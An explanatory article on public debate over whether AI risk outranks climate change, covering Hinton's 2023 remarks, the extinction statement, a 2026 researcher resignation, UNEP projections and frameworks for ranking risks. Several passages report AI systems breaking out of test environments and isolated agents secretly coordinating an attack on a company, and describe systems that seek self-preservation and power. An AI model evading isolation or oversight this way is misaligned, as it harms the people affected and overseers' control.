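# Ranking AI risk against climate change in public debate

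## The two risks and the occasions on which they were compared

Since 2023, scientists, technology executives and newspaper columnists have claimed that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity more urgently than climate change. Climate advocates and critics of the AI industry have objected to the comparison, and many of the latter think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The dispute took shape in May 2023, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped to invent. It intensified greatly in September 2026, after a young researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight.

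A ranking claim is a public statement that one risk is greater, more urgent or more deserving of effort than another. Some ranking claims name both AI and climate change, while others put AI above every other danger and so include climate change only by implication.

Many of these claims depend on the idea of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Such a collapse includes futures in which people survive but can never regain what they have lost, for instance under a regime that nobody can remove. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count as existential if the survivors could rebuild.

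People who work on AI often quote a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They can't calculate it from past cases because there are none. Two people may also mean different things by the term, since one may count only extinction within ten years and the other any lasting catastrophe at any date.

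### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Those who fear a catastrophe mostly have two routes in mind, loss of control and misuse.

The risk of losing control of AI comes from how companies make it. They train a system on large amounts of data and reward it for good results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully check what aims the training has produced. Alignment research tries to make a system pursue what its developers intend. If alignment failed in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Many researchers worry most about self-improvement, in which an AI system does AI research and builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn, faster than people can supervise. This "intelligence explosion" is central to the fear that International Business Times'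 *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* attributes to Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, from June 2023, describes a slower version of the risk, driven by competition and requiring no single moment of takeover. In its account, each company gives its systems more access to the internet, bank accounts and machinery because its rivals do, and the systems that spread furthest are those that tend to preserve themselves and gather power.

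Misuse means that a user wants to do harm and the system does what the user wants. Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, listed AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the routes to disaster.

Even the people who give the gravest warnings do not think today's AI systems could end humanity. Coxon told CNN that there is "no risk of extinction" right now, because current models could damage infrastructure by hacking but are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. The argument that AI is an existential risk therefore rests on a forecast about systems nobody has built yet. AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost work, are a separate matter.

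### How much warming current policies imply

Climate change forecasts are based on decades of measurement. Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments are doing about greenhouse gases with what their agreed temperature goals require. It published its latest comparison, the Emissions Gap Report 2026, on October 21, 2026.

Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's three projections of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100. If governments continue their current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C and keep rising afterwards. If they carry out their climate pledges in full and keep up similar efforts, it would reach 2.6°C. If they also meet their additional net-zero targets, it would reach about 2.1°C. Press reports often lead with the middle figure, as NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius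 Warming This Century* did, but that figure depends on governments fulfilling pledges that their current policies would not meet.

The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but UNEP now considers exceeding 1.5°C unavoidable. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that even in the best pathway in UNEP's report, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century before falling. That pathway requires global emissions to fall 45 per cent from 2025 levels by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. The outlook is worse than it was a year earlier, which the report's co-author Anne Olhoff attributed to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV. Emissions growth has slowed, however,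 from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016.

Most climate scientists do not forecast human extinction from warming, mainly because it has no single threshold beyond which everyone dies. Passing 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk", according to UNEP's summary, which is reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Each further fraction of a degree, and each further year above the limit, raises the chance of irreversible change in ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean currents and coral reefs. Scientists estimate that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would add around 0.1°C to peak warming.

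Climate change is already harming people severely. Launching the report, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, listed harms including deadly floods, heatwaves, wildfires and crippled economies, and said that those least responsible suffer "first and worst". But because the harm is spread unevenly across places and decades, there would be survivors, and there would be time to adapt and to cut emissions further. A world 2.8°C warmer would probably be poorer and more dangerous, but with large parts still able to support farms and cities. Much worse outcomes are possible if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, or if famine and war compound the damage.

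### May 2023

Fear of thinking machines is much older than the comparison with climate change. Prospect magazine traces the modern warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the stories behind them to the nineteenth century. In March 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

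Hinton left Google in May, after more than a decade there. His research on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, had won him a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Fortune reported in October 2023 that he had left partly to speak out about the risks and press for regulation. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed it. Soon after the news of his resignation, he told Reuters that AI had become a bigger threat to humans than climate change.

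On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, with Hinton's name first among the signatures. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to a short preamble, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to show them how many others shared that concern.

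Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories to the statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. Two other signatories work on climate change. Bill McKibben is among the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, and Alan Robock is a professor of climate science at Rutgers University.

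The sentence does not mention climate change or rank AI above any other danger. The word "alongside" puts the dangers side by side, and "such as" leaves the list open. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was stronger, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

In the press release, Hendrycks explained why the statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He said the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19 and concluded that it was not too early to prepare for AI. He cited nuclear war as a danger that governments had successfully cooperated to reduce. Neither the press release nor the Center's newsletter the following week gives a reason for leaving out climate change. The organisers had no general objection to the analogy, since the newsletter uses climate change, along with traffic jams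 and overfishing, to explain why competing AI companies might all act against their common interest. Hendrycks did defend the statement's brevity, telling the *New York Times* that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message", as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. However, he was talking about policies, not about which risks to name.

Others noticed the gap at once and offered explanations that may be right, though none came from the people who wrote the statement. The Canadian education researcher Downes called the absence of climate change "notable" and suspected that the signatories had publicity in mind. Readers of *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* discussed the omission on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on existential risk. One thought that mentioning climate change would have brought attacks from both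 the American left, which would see too little concern for the climate, and the right, which would conclude that AI risk was equally political. Another suspected that many potential signatories would have refused to put AI on a par with climate change. A third thought that pandemics and nuclear war were closer to what people fear from AI because they involve fewer actors and strike more suddenly than climate change. One reader regretted the omission because climate change was, in their view, the one major risk that the world was handling fairly well, so a call for the same attention to AI would have meant more.

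### September 2026

Three years later the subject returned to the front pages. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards.

On Tuesday, September 8, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which implicitly ranks AI above the burning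 of fossil fuels.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, put the reach of the posts at more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon was not a senior figure. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before any of his shares vested, which he cited as evidence that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared the pressure to do so as the race went on. He suggested a temporary halt to improving the models' capabilities.

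Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that the figure is a personal estimate. Its meaning is unusually clear for a p(doom) because Hubinger specified both the outcome and the period. Hinton, by then a Nobel laureate, called the estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9.

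Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to secure "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI before it was too late.

On September 12, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry in an essay entitled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His own employees had just prompted the alarm. According to ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would accept them too, while President Donald Trump rejected guardrails on AI.

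By then many people were worrying about AI in the terms that others had long used for climate change. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, a September 17 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2026) described two "almost completely distinct groups" of scientifically literate people who expect catastrophe, one from warming and the other from AI. He found their lack of interaction peculiar and suspected that it had helped to link climate fears with the centre-left and AI fears with the libertarian right in many countries, though he did not think this pattern was fixed. Five weeks later, UNEP released its new warming figures. Governments were due to meet in Antalya, Turkey, on November 9 for their annual climate summit.

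## Who ranks AI risk above climate change, and what they said

### Hinton's interview with Reuters

Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters in an interview on May 5, 2023 that he thought AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. In the Reuters report, which Insurance Journal reprinted, he first said that he would not like to "devalue climate change" or tell people not to worry about it, and he called it "a huge risk too". People often cite the interview as the occasion when he called AI a bigger threat than climate change, but his words were more careful than that.

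Hinton hedged his claim, which was about the urgency of the risk rather than its size. Urgency here means how much people lose by acting later instead of now. A burst pipe is more urgent than subsidence, even if the subsidence will eventually do more damage to the house. Nothing in the interview suggests that he expected AI to kill more people than climate change, or thought it more likely to.

Hinton's reason concerned remedies. With climate change "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, he said, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". This is a point about tractability, meaning how far additional effort would reduce a risk. It doesn't make AI urgent by itself, because an unsolved problem can wait if it is far enough away. The argument also requires the danger to be near, and later in the interview Hinton described AI as an existential risk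 "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". If the research will take a long time and the deadline may be soon, delay is dangerous. That is a sensible argument, but it depends on his forecast of when machines will overtake people, which he had only recently brought forward by decades. It also overlooks the harm done by delay on climate change, where every year of emissions adds to peak warming even though the remedy is known.

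Hinton disagreed with the March 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause. He told Reuters that the pause was "utterly unrealistic" and that he wanted a lot of resources put into working out what to do instead. Around the same time, he told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't". He also tweeted on May 5 that development should continue because of its possible benefits, with "comparable resources" going into safety. Both remarks are reported in Daniel (2023), *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, an article for Fortune.

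Hinton accepted "stop burning carbon" as an answer to climate change because it would work if countries did it, but he rejected the obvious counterpart, "stop building more capable AI", because countries would not do it. If he had applied the same test to both, the two problems would have looked more alike. They would still differ, because a world that has replaced fossil fuels can carry on with other sources of energy, while a pause in AI only gives researchers more time to work on a problem they still have to solve.

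### How headlines changed the claim

Reuters opened its report by saying that AI "could pose a 'more urgent' threat to humanity than climate change", which is close to what Hinton said. Other outlets used the same few sentences but reported them less accurately. The Hill's *AI pioneer says threat may overshadow climate change* (2023) kept the uncertainty and printed the full quotation, but "overshadow" suggests a larger danger rather than a more urgent one.

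Three days after the interview, Fortune ran a headline describing AI as "a bigger threat than climate change". In the article, Daniel wrote that even the threat of climate change "doesn't compare" to AI. He then quoted Hinton's words in full, including the remark that climate change is a huge risk too, so an attentive reader could see that the quotation did not support Daniel's introduction to it.

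In *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity*, HotHardware shortened Hinton's quotation to "I wouldn't like to devalue climate change. I wouldn't like to say that", followed directly by the line about urgency. It omitted the sentence calling climate change a huge risk. The headline also presented Hinton as more worried about AI, although his judgement was about which problem might become more pressing.

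### What Hinton has said since

Hinton contrasted the remedies again after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. Asked in an interview what would allay his fears about AI, he said that AI was rather different from climate change, where everybody knows that the world must stop burning carbon and the obstacles are political will and companies with large profits to protect. Two months later he advised that AI regulation should start as climate policy did, with scientists agreeing on the cause of the problem and how to fix it, as Kalvapalle (2024) reported for the University of Toronto's news service. In both remarks he treated AI as a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, as climate change once was.

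By 2026 he was putting more emphasis on the neglect of AI safety. Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), an AFP report from an April conference in Geneva, quotes him as saying that it was urgent to solve the problem of living with superintelligent AI and that "maybe one percent" of work on AI went into making it safer. In 2023 he had asked for safety to receive resources comparable to those spent on development, so by his rough estimate the companies had fallen far short.

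In interviews in November 2026 he drew his comparisons from nuclear power. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report of his interview with Channel 4 News, says he likened that summer's attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He said AI had not yet had its Chernobyl but would, and that perhaps people would then come to their senses.

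He had also changed his mind about slowing down. According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he told CNN that it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" before people had worked out how to coexist with them. 24 Chasa reports that he wanted the race slowed and no longer accepted competition with China as a reason to keep going, although he had offered that reason himself in 2023. He still doesn't claim to know how to make a superintelligence safe. But slowing down is something governments and companies could do in the meantime, so his support for it weakens the contrast he drew with carbon.

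### Claims that AI is the larger danger

Later writers have given three reasons for ranking AI risk above climate change: the possible harm is greater, it will come sooner, and it gets too little attention for its size. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. Many writers make all three at once. In *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, a Spectator column from early 2024, Thomas wrote that AI doom would "come much faster and be vastly worse" than the most pessimistic climate forecast, and that almost nobody had heard of it.

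The argument that AI is the larger risk usually rests on p(doom). The philosopher Toby Ord had already published estimates that put the existential risk from AI well above that from climate change, but newspaper versions of the argument draw mostly on figures that researchers and executives have given in interviews. The clearest example is *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator Australia, September 4, 2026). The article accepts that climate change is real and grave. It says climate change will cost trillions, submerge river deltas and, by a World Health Organization estimate, cause 250,000 additional deaths a year, but that humanity is sure to survive it.

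The article contrasts this with the odds given by people who build AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance that things go very badly at 25 per cent, Hinton has used figures of 10 and 20 per cent, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers found a mean of 14.4 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. The article argues that a 5 per cent chance of losing all of humanity very soon is worse than losing many people over decades, so even the experts' most optimistic figure for AI is probably more frightening than the climatologists' most pessimistic one.

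The calculation has some merit, because if extinction is far worse than any disaster with survivors, even a small chance of it can outweigh a near-certain smaller harm. But the numbers don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's 25 per cent, as the article quotes it, is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. A few lines earlier, the article says that no climatologist ever claimed a one-in-four chance of nobody being alive in 2040. This implies that somebody has claimed it about AI, which Amodei's figure does not show. The survey's figures also don't support the phrase "very soon", since the article gives no period for them.

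The remark about the experts' lowest estimate is wrong. The list of estimates that Thomas had copied from the website of the campaign group PauseAI begins with Yann LeCun, then at Meta and one of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, at less than 0.01 per cent. It ends with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at more than 99 per cent. Thomas discounted LeCun's estimate because LeCun had recently scoffed at the idea that companies were close to generating video from text, days before OpenAI demonstrated it. That is a fair criticism of LeCun's forecasting, but it is one mistake, and those who gave the highest estimates had not been tested in the same way. Thomas also acknowledged that some of the experts meant enslavement by machines while others meant extinction.

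An article in The Spectator Australia argues that the evidence is no longer just theoretical, citing the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and organised an attack on a real company. The episode makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

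In an interview with the Guardian, Hinton responded to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent estimate rested on neither science nor research. According to an account of the interview published in November 2026 by Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language newspaper, Hinton answered that he was not predicting a particular event. He said people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that the number was a way of conveying that the risk is serious even though nobody knows exactly how serious. This is a good reason to act on AI risk, but a much weaker basis for ranking it against climate change, because a ranking requires a reasonable idea of the odds for both.

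### Claims that AI will come sooner

Jack Hopkins, who writes a political newsletter in the United States, called AI a bigger priority than climate change, then narrowed the claim in an author's note to *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, published on September 15, 2026 (Hopkins, 2026). He stood by the remark, which he had made over the weekend, but now found it "too broad". He had meant that AI was developing faster than laws and institutions could adapt, and that decisions in the next few years could affect how people handle every other problem, including warming. He did not think climate change should get less attention as a result.

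He thought most disputes over the comparison go wrong because people argue about magnitude when the real difference is time. The oceans take up heat over centuries, and carbon dioxide already in the air will cause warming over decades. This inertia is terrible because nobody can undo the damage already on its way, but it also means that climate change cannot end civilisation in 2027. For AI, he cited Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the entire internet, and Coxon's view that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

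Hopkins then objected to his own argument, saying that scientists measure warming with thermometers, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast, made largely by people who work in the industry producing the danger. He therefore called AI the sooner risk but refused to call it the bigger one. He added that urgency should decide what people attend to now, because they have limited attention even if they can be concerned about many things.

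He partly agrees with Hinton on remedies. He says governments won't act on climate change even though the problem is solved, while companies are racing towards the alignment problem without a solution, and he cites Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet. But he thinks AI may be easier to fix, because cutting emissions requires eight billion people and every government to cooperate, whereas AI requires an agreement among a few thousand people at roughly five companies, some of whose leaders had just asked for a slower pace.

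Hinton was talking about making a superintelligence safe, which nobody knows how to do, while Hopkins was talking about getting companies to slow down, which needs no scientific discovery. Even for that task, Hopkins's count of a few thousand people is too low because it omits governments, and President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI that same week.

Some people who work on climate change have argued to others in the climate movement that AI threatens humanity sooner than warming does. *A runaway AI tech crisis forecasts a grim future for humans* (2026), from the Australian climate campaign Vote Climate One, predicts that superintelligent AI will probably determine humanity's future within five years, well before warming makes the planet uninhabitable. It adds that such systems might also rescue people from the climate crisis.

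*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint on the social science server SocArXiv, is more cautious. It examines what it would mean for the relative value of near-term and long-term climate research if technological risks materialised faster than many climate impacts. It outlines three broad scenarios for AI and considers changes to graduate education, how researchers communicate, and their contact with people who work on AI safety. It recommends no single response and remains committed to addressing the climate crisis.

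In a forum post addressed to climate researchers, the writer drew a timeline with climate tipping points along the top, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in ways that are hard to reverse. Underneath are forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a system that can pass as human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car with robotic limbs. The median forecast was 2033, with a 25% probability of arrival before 2028 and a 25% probability of arrival after 2045.

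The author deliberately used the earliest dates in the literature for climate change. Even so, the collapse of the Atlantic currents that keep Europe mild falls between 2037 and 2055, a range the author calls particularly speculative, and its effects would unfold over decades. The Amazon rainforest would die back even more slowly. The author considers termination shock the most likely route from climate change to the collapse of civilisation. Governments would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, let emissions rise in the meantime, and then abruptly stop spraying, causing temperatures to shoot up. The worst version would require decades of spraying first. The author concludes that climate researchers should stop calling climate change the number one problem and do more work that brings benefits soon, such as cutting air pollution and opening cooling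 centres.

The timeline compares the arrival of a technology with the onset of physical damage, but AGI could arrive in 2033 without a catastrophe following. The author knows this and makes the conclusion conditional on AGI being either very dangerous or powerful enough to make climate change much easier to solve. The author also takes seriously the possibility that AGI comes late and climate disasters early, and that a smaller climate shock starts a war between great powers while countries are competing to build AI.

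A deeper difficulty for both the post and Hopkins's newsletter is that harm that arrives later may still have to be prevented early. The post concedes that warming could commit the West Antarctic ice sheet to melting relatively soon, although the melting would take a very long time. In that case, the chance to prevent it would end long before the sea rose. So an AI catastrophe could come first without AI being the more urgent problem, since urgency depends on when the chance to act runs out.

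### Claims that AI gets too little attention

A writer in *The Spectator Australia* was as annoyed by the press coverage as by the danger. In July 2026 a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians after an onboard chip selected the final target. When the *New York Times* reported this, other outlets gave it a few paragraphs. By the writer's "unscientific count", the British media ran 156 articles on hosepipe bans, a dozen opinion pieces on bad wine harvests and at least 15 stern editorials on the climate the same weekend.

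The Spectator Australia's explanation is that climate change makes a better story. It has villains and penance, and it gives people small jobs, such as recycling or installing a heat pump, while "there is no 'bag for life' against superintelligence". The author also complains that few readers will have heard of ControlAI, a small campaign group that has persuaded 125 British politicians from several parties to sign a statement recognising the risk of extinction from AI. The author ends by asking for "proportion" and says that nobody needs to stop writing about the climate.

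This request is more modest than the headline suggests, and the explanation is plausible. The count is poor evidence, however, because an article about a hosepipe ban gives practical information about water use rather than warning of a threat to civilisation. The drone strike is an example of autonomous weapons killing people now, which is a different worry from extinction.

The complaint also became outdated quickly. Coxon resigned four days after publication, and later that month Mint's climate columnists, Bhattacharya and Bera, wrote in *Our house is on fire* that the dangers of AI had occupied much of the past week's global conversation. Their piece was a reply arguing that people should fear climate change more. Money and research effort change more slowly than headlines, so Hinton's rough figure of one per cent is better evidence of neglect than a weekend's newspapers. Even a reliable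 figure would not settle how much attention AI deserves, which depends on how large and how close the danger is.

Other writers have compared the two risks without ranking them. In *CALLING THE ODDS ON DOOMSDAY*, the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt puts AI "right up there" with the climate crisis and nuclear war, partly because he fears that both AI and the climate could pass a point of no return. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, accuses liberals, journalists and academics of dismissing AI risk just as the political right once dismissed global warming.

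### Bill Gates's two essays

Gates co-founded Microsoft and has funded clean energy for years, so his views on both AI and climate change carry unusual weight. He published a long memo on climate change on October 28, 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, and a nearly 6,000-word essay on AI ten months later. Together, they can make it look as if he has switched his allegiance from climate change to AI.

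In his memo *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) called climate change serious and wanted to keep backing the inventions that would bring emissions to zero. He rejected what he called the "doomsday view" and expected people to be able to "live and thrive in most places on Earth" for the foreseeable future. Dawn lists his three truths: climate change will not end civilisation, temperature is not the best measure of progress, and health and prosperity are the strongest defences against warming. Worland (2025) reported in TIME that the memo had "ignited a firestorm".

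Gates did rank priorities in the memo, but he mainly weighed climate spending against the health and development programmes that help poor countries cope with warming. He did not want governments to cut those programmes to pay for climate spending. According to PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*, he urged leaders to ask whether the little money set aside for climate was going to the right things.

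Gates's essay of August 26, 2026 implicitly ranks AI above climate change, since it puts AI at the top of the world's agenda. Its wording is narrower than most reports of it. In an abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates asks how people can use AI to make the world fairer and how they can protect those it harms, including workers who lose their livelihoods. He writes that answering these questions and acting on the answers "should be the world's top priority".

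The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) applied the phrase to addressing a grave threat "to jobs and human life". Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, applied it to making AI a force for good, which is closer to what Gates wrote.

Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) lists grave dangers, including cyber and biological risks and systems that humans might struggle to control. But the abridged essay is mainly about unemployment, crime and children's development. Gates argues that AI should take priority because new institutions will take years to build and the disruption is already beginning. "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly," he writes.

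This argument is strictly about urgency, and it would hold even if AI never threatened anyone with extinction. The memo's claim that civilisation will survive climate change is about the size of the harm, so the two can't simply be joined. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* grouped AI with climate change and nuclear proliferation as problems needing global solutions, but the comparison appears to be the reporter's own. The abridged essay mentions climate change once, as a difficulty for farmers in poor countries, whom Gates expects AI to help.

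## What a ranking measures

Gates's memo and essay are hard to combine because one is about size and the other about urgency. Hopkins saw the same problem in the whole debate and wrote that the comparison "collapses two different axes into one number". There are at least four axes. Someone who calls one danger worse or more urgent than another may mean that its expected harm is greater, that a year's delay would do more harm, that extra effort would achieve more, or that the evidence for it is stronger. AI can rank first on one of these and climate change on another.

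### Four ways to compare two risks

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. With R for expected harm, p for probability and L for loss:

R = p × L

A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 both give an expected harm of 10 lives. When a danger has several possible outcomes, as warming does, its expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its loss.

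Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks the loss down further and writes risk as R = H × E × V. H is the probability of a hazard such as an earthquake, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable those things are. The same earthquake does more harm in a crowded city than in a desert because E is larger, and more in a city of weak buildings because V is larger. For AI, Benthall finds that E is enormous, since it could include every human life until the sun burns out, but that the hazard is too vague, because "AI" does not name any particular event. He also asks what could be "similarly bad" to extinction, which the usual definition of existential risk does answer.

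Urgency is the cost of a year's delay, which is the difference between two expected harms:

U = R(start next year) − R(start now)

A huge danger can have a small U if next year's effort would work as well as this year's. For climate change, U is fairly steady. Each year of emissions at the current rate adds about a fiftieth of a degree to peak warming, and a single year matters much more only if it takes the climate past a tipping point. For AI, U depends mainly on when a company might build an uncontrollable system, which nobody knows. Waiting from 2026 to 2027 uses up half the time left to prevent it if it would happen in 2028, but only about 3 per cent if it would happen in 2060.

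Climate change also has deadlines. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues rank it above AI, partly because they think governments must cut emissions by 18 per cent before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Someone deciding where to work or give money needs a different number, the amount of harm that an extra unit of effort would prevent. If extra effort Δe reduces expected harm by ΔR, then:

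T = ΔR ÷ Δe

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses this criterion. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) says it ranks problems by where "additional work and resources will have the greatest positive impact", given what the rest of society is already doing. People who use this approach often estimate T from three things: the size of the problem, the share of it that a given increase in resources would solve, and how few resources it has now. A neglected problem can rank above a larger one because the first people to work on it can do the easiest and most useful things. Such a ranking is therefore advice about where the next person or dollar should go. It doesn't follow that society as a whole should spend more on AI than on climate change, and the order could change if enough people took the advice.

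Hinton said that warming has a known remedy and AI does not. He offered this as a reason for urgency about AI, but on this criterion it favours climate work. Climate policy has also produced results. Chico Harlan reported in the *New York Times* in September 2026 that scientists now expected about 2.6°C of warming, down from earlier projections of as much as 4°C. UNEP's figure for current policies, published a month later, was slightly higher, but the improvement is still large. The case for AI on this criterion therefore rests on neglect. Hardly anyone works on its dangers, so an extra researcher might make an unusually large difference.

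Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, had always worried more about climate change than about AI. In 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 multiplied by the world's population. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 per cent is assumed, and nobody has shown that mathematics would achieve it. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute, expects a far bigger effect from something like an international treaty to slow AI development. By the same calculation, even a one-in-a-million reduction would save 8,200 expected lives, so the answer depends largely on the reduction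 assumed.

Confidence is how closely the credible estimates agree. A crude measure is the highest estimate divided by the lowest:

S = p(highest) ÷ p(lowest)

If S is 2, using a different expert's estimates usually won't change a ranking, but if S is 10,000, the ranking may depend entirely on which expert is chosen. A danger estimated with low confidence could still be large, since the truth could lie anywhere in the range. Low confidence also makes research more valuable, because a better estimate might change what people decide to do.

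### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known attempt to put both dangers on one scale is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimated the chance that each of several causes would lead to an existential catastrophe, one that ends or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, in the following hundred years. He gave about 1 in 10 for AI whose aims conflict with those of humanity, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimates made AI 100 times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

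Ord did not claim much precision for his estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an essay by a sympathetic reader, quotes his warning that nobody should take the numbers to be completely objective, and that their purpose is to show "the right order of magnitude". His figure for AI is 100 times his figure for climate change, so the ranking could hold despite large errors, provided they didn't run in opposite directions. If his figure for AI were ten times too high and his figure for climate change ten times too low, the two risks would be equal.

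The estimates also allow for people's efforts to reduce each danger. Ord's best guess of 1 in 1,000 for climate change assumes that the world will keep responding to it, so the figure is a poor argument for moving money out of climate policy.

Nearly four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed the main risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought some developments had raised the risk from AI and others had lowered it. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because projections of emissions were lower and scientists had narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide in the air doubles). However, between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, lowered the temperatures at which it expects severe impacts. The world may therefore warm less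 than scientists once feared but suffer more from each degree.

In September 2026 Ord told Harlan that he thought AI was more of a risk to humanity's survival than climate change. His ranking applies only to the risk of humanity ending. It doesn't settle which danger will kill more people in the next twenty years if humanity survives both, or which one a government should spend its next billion on.

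### A worked example

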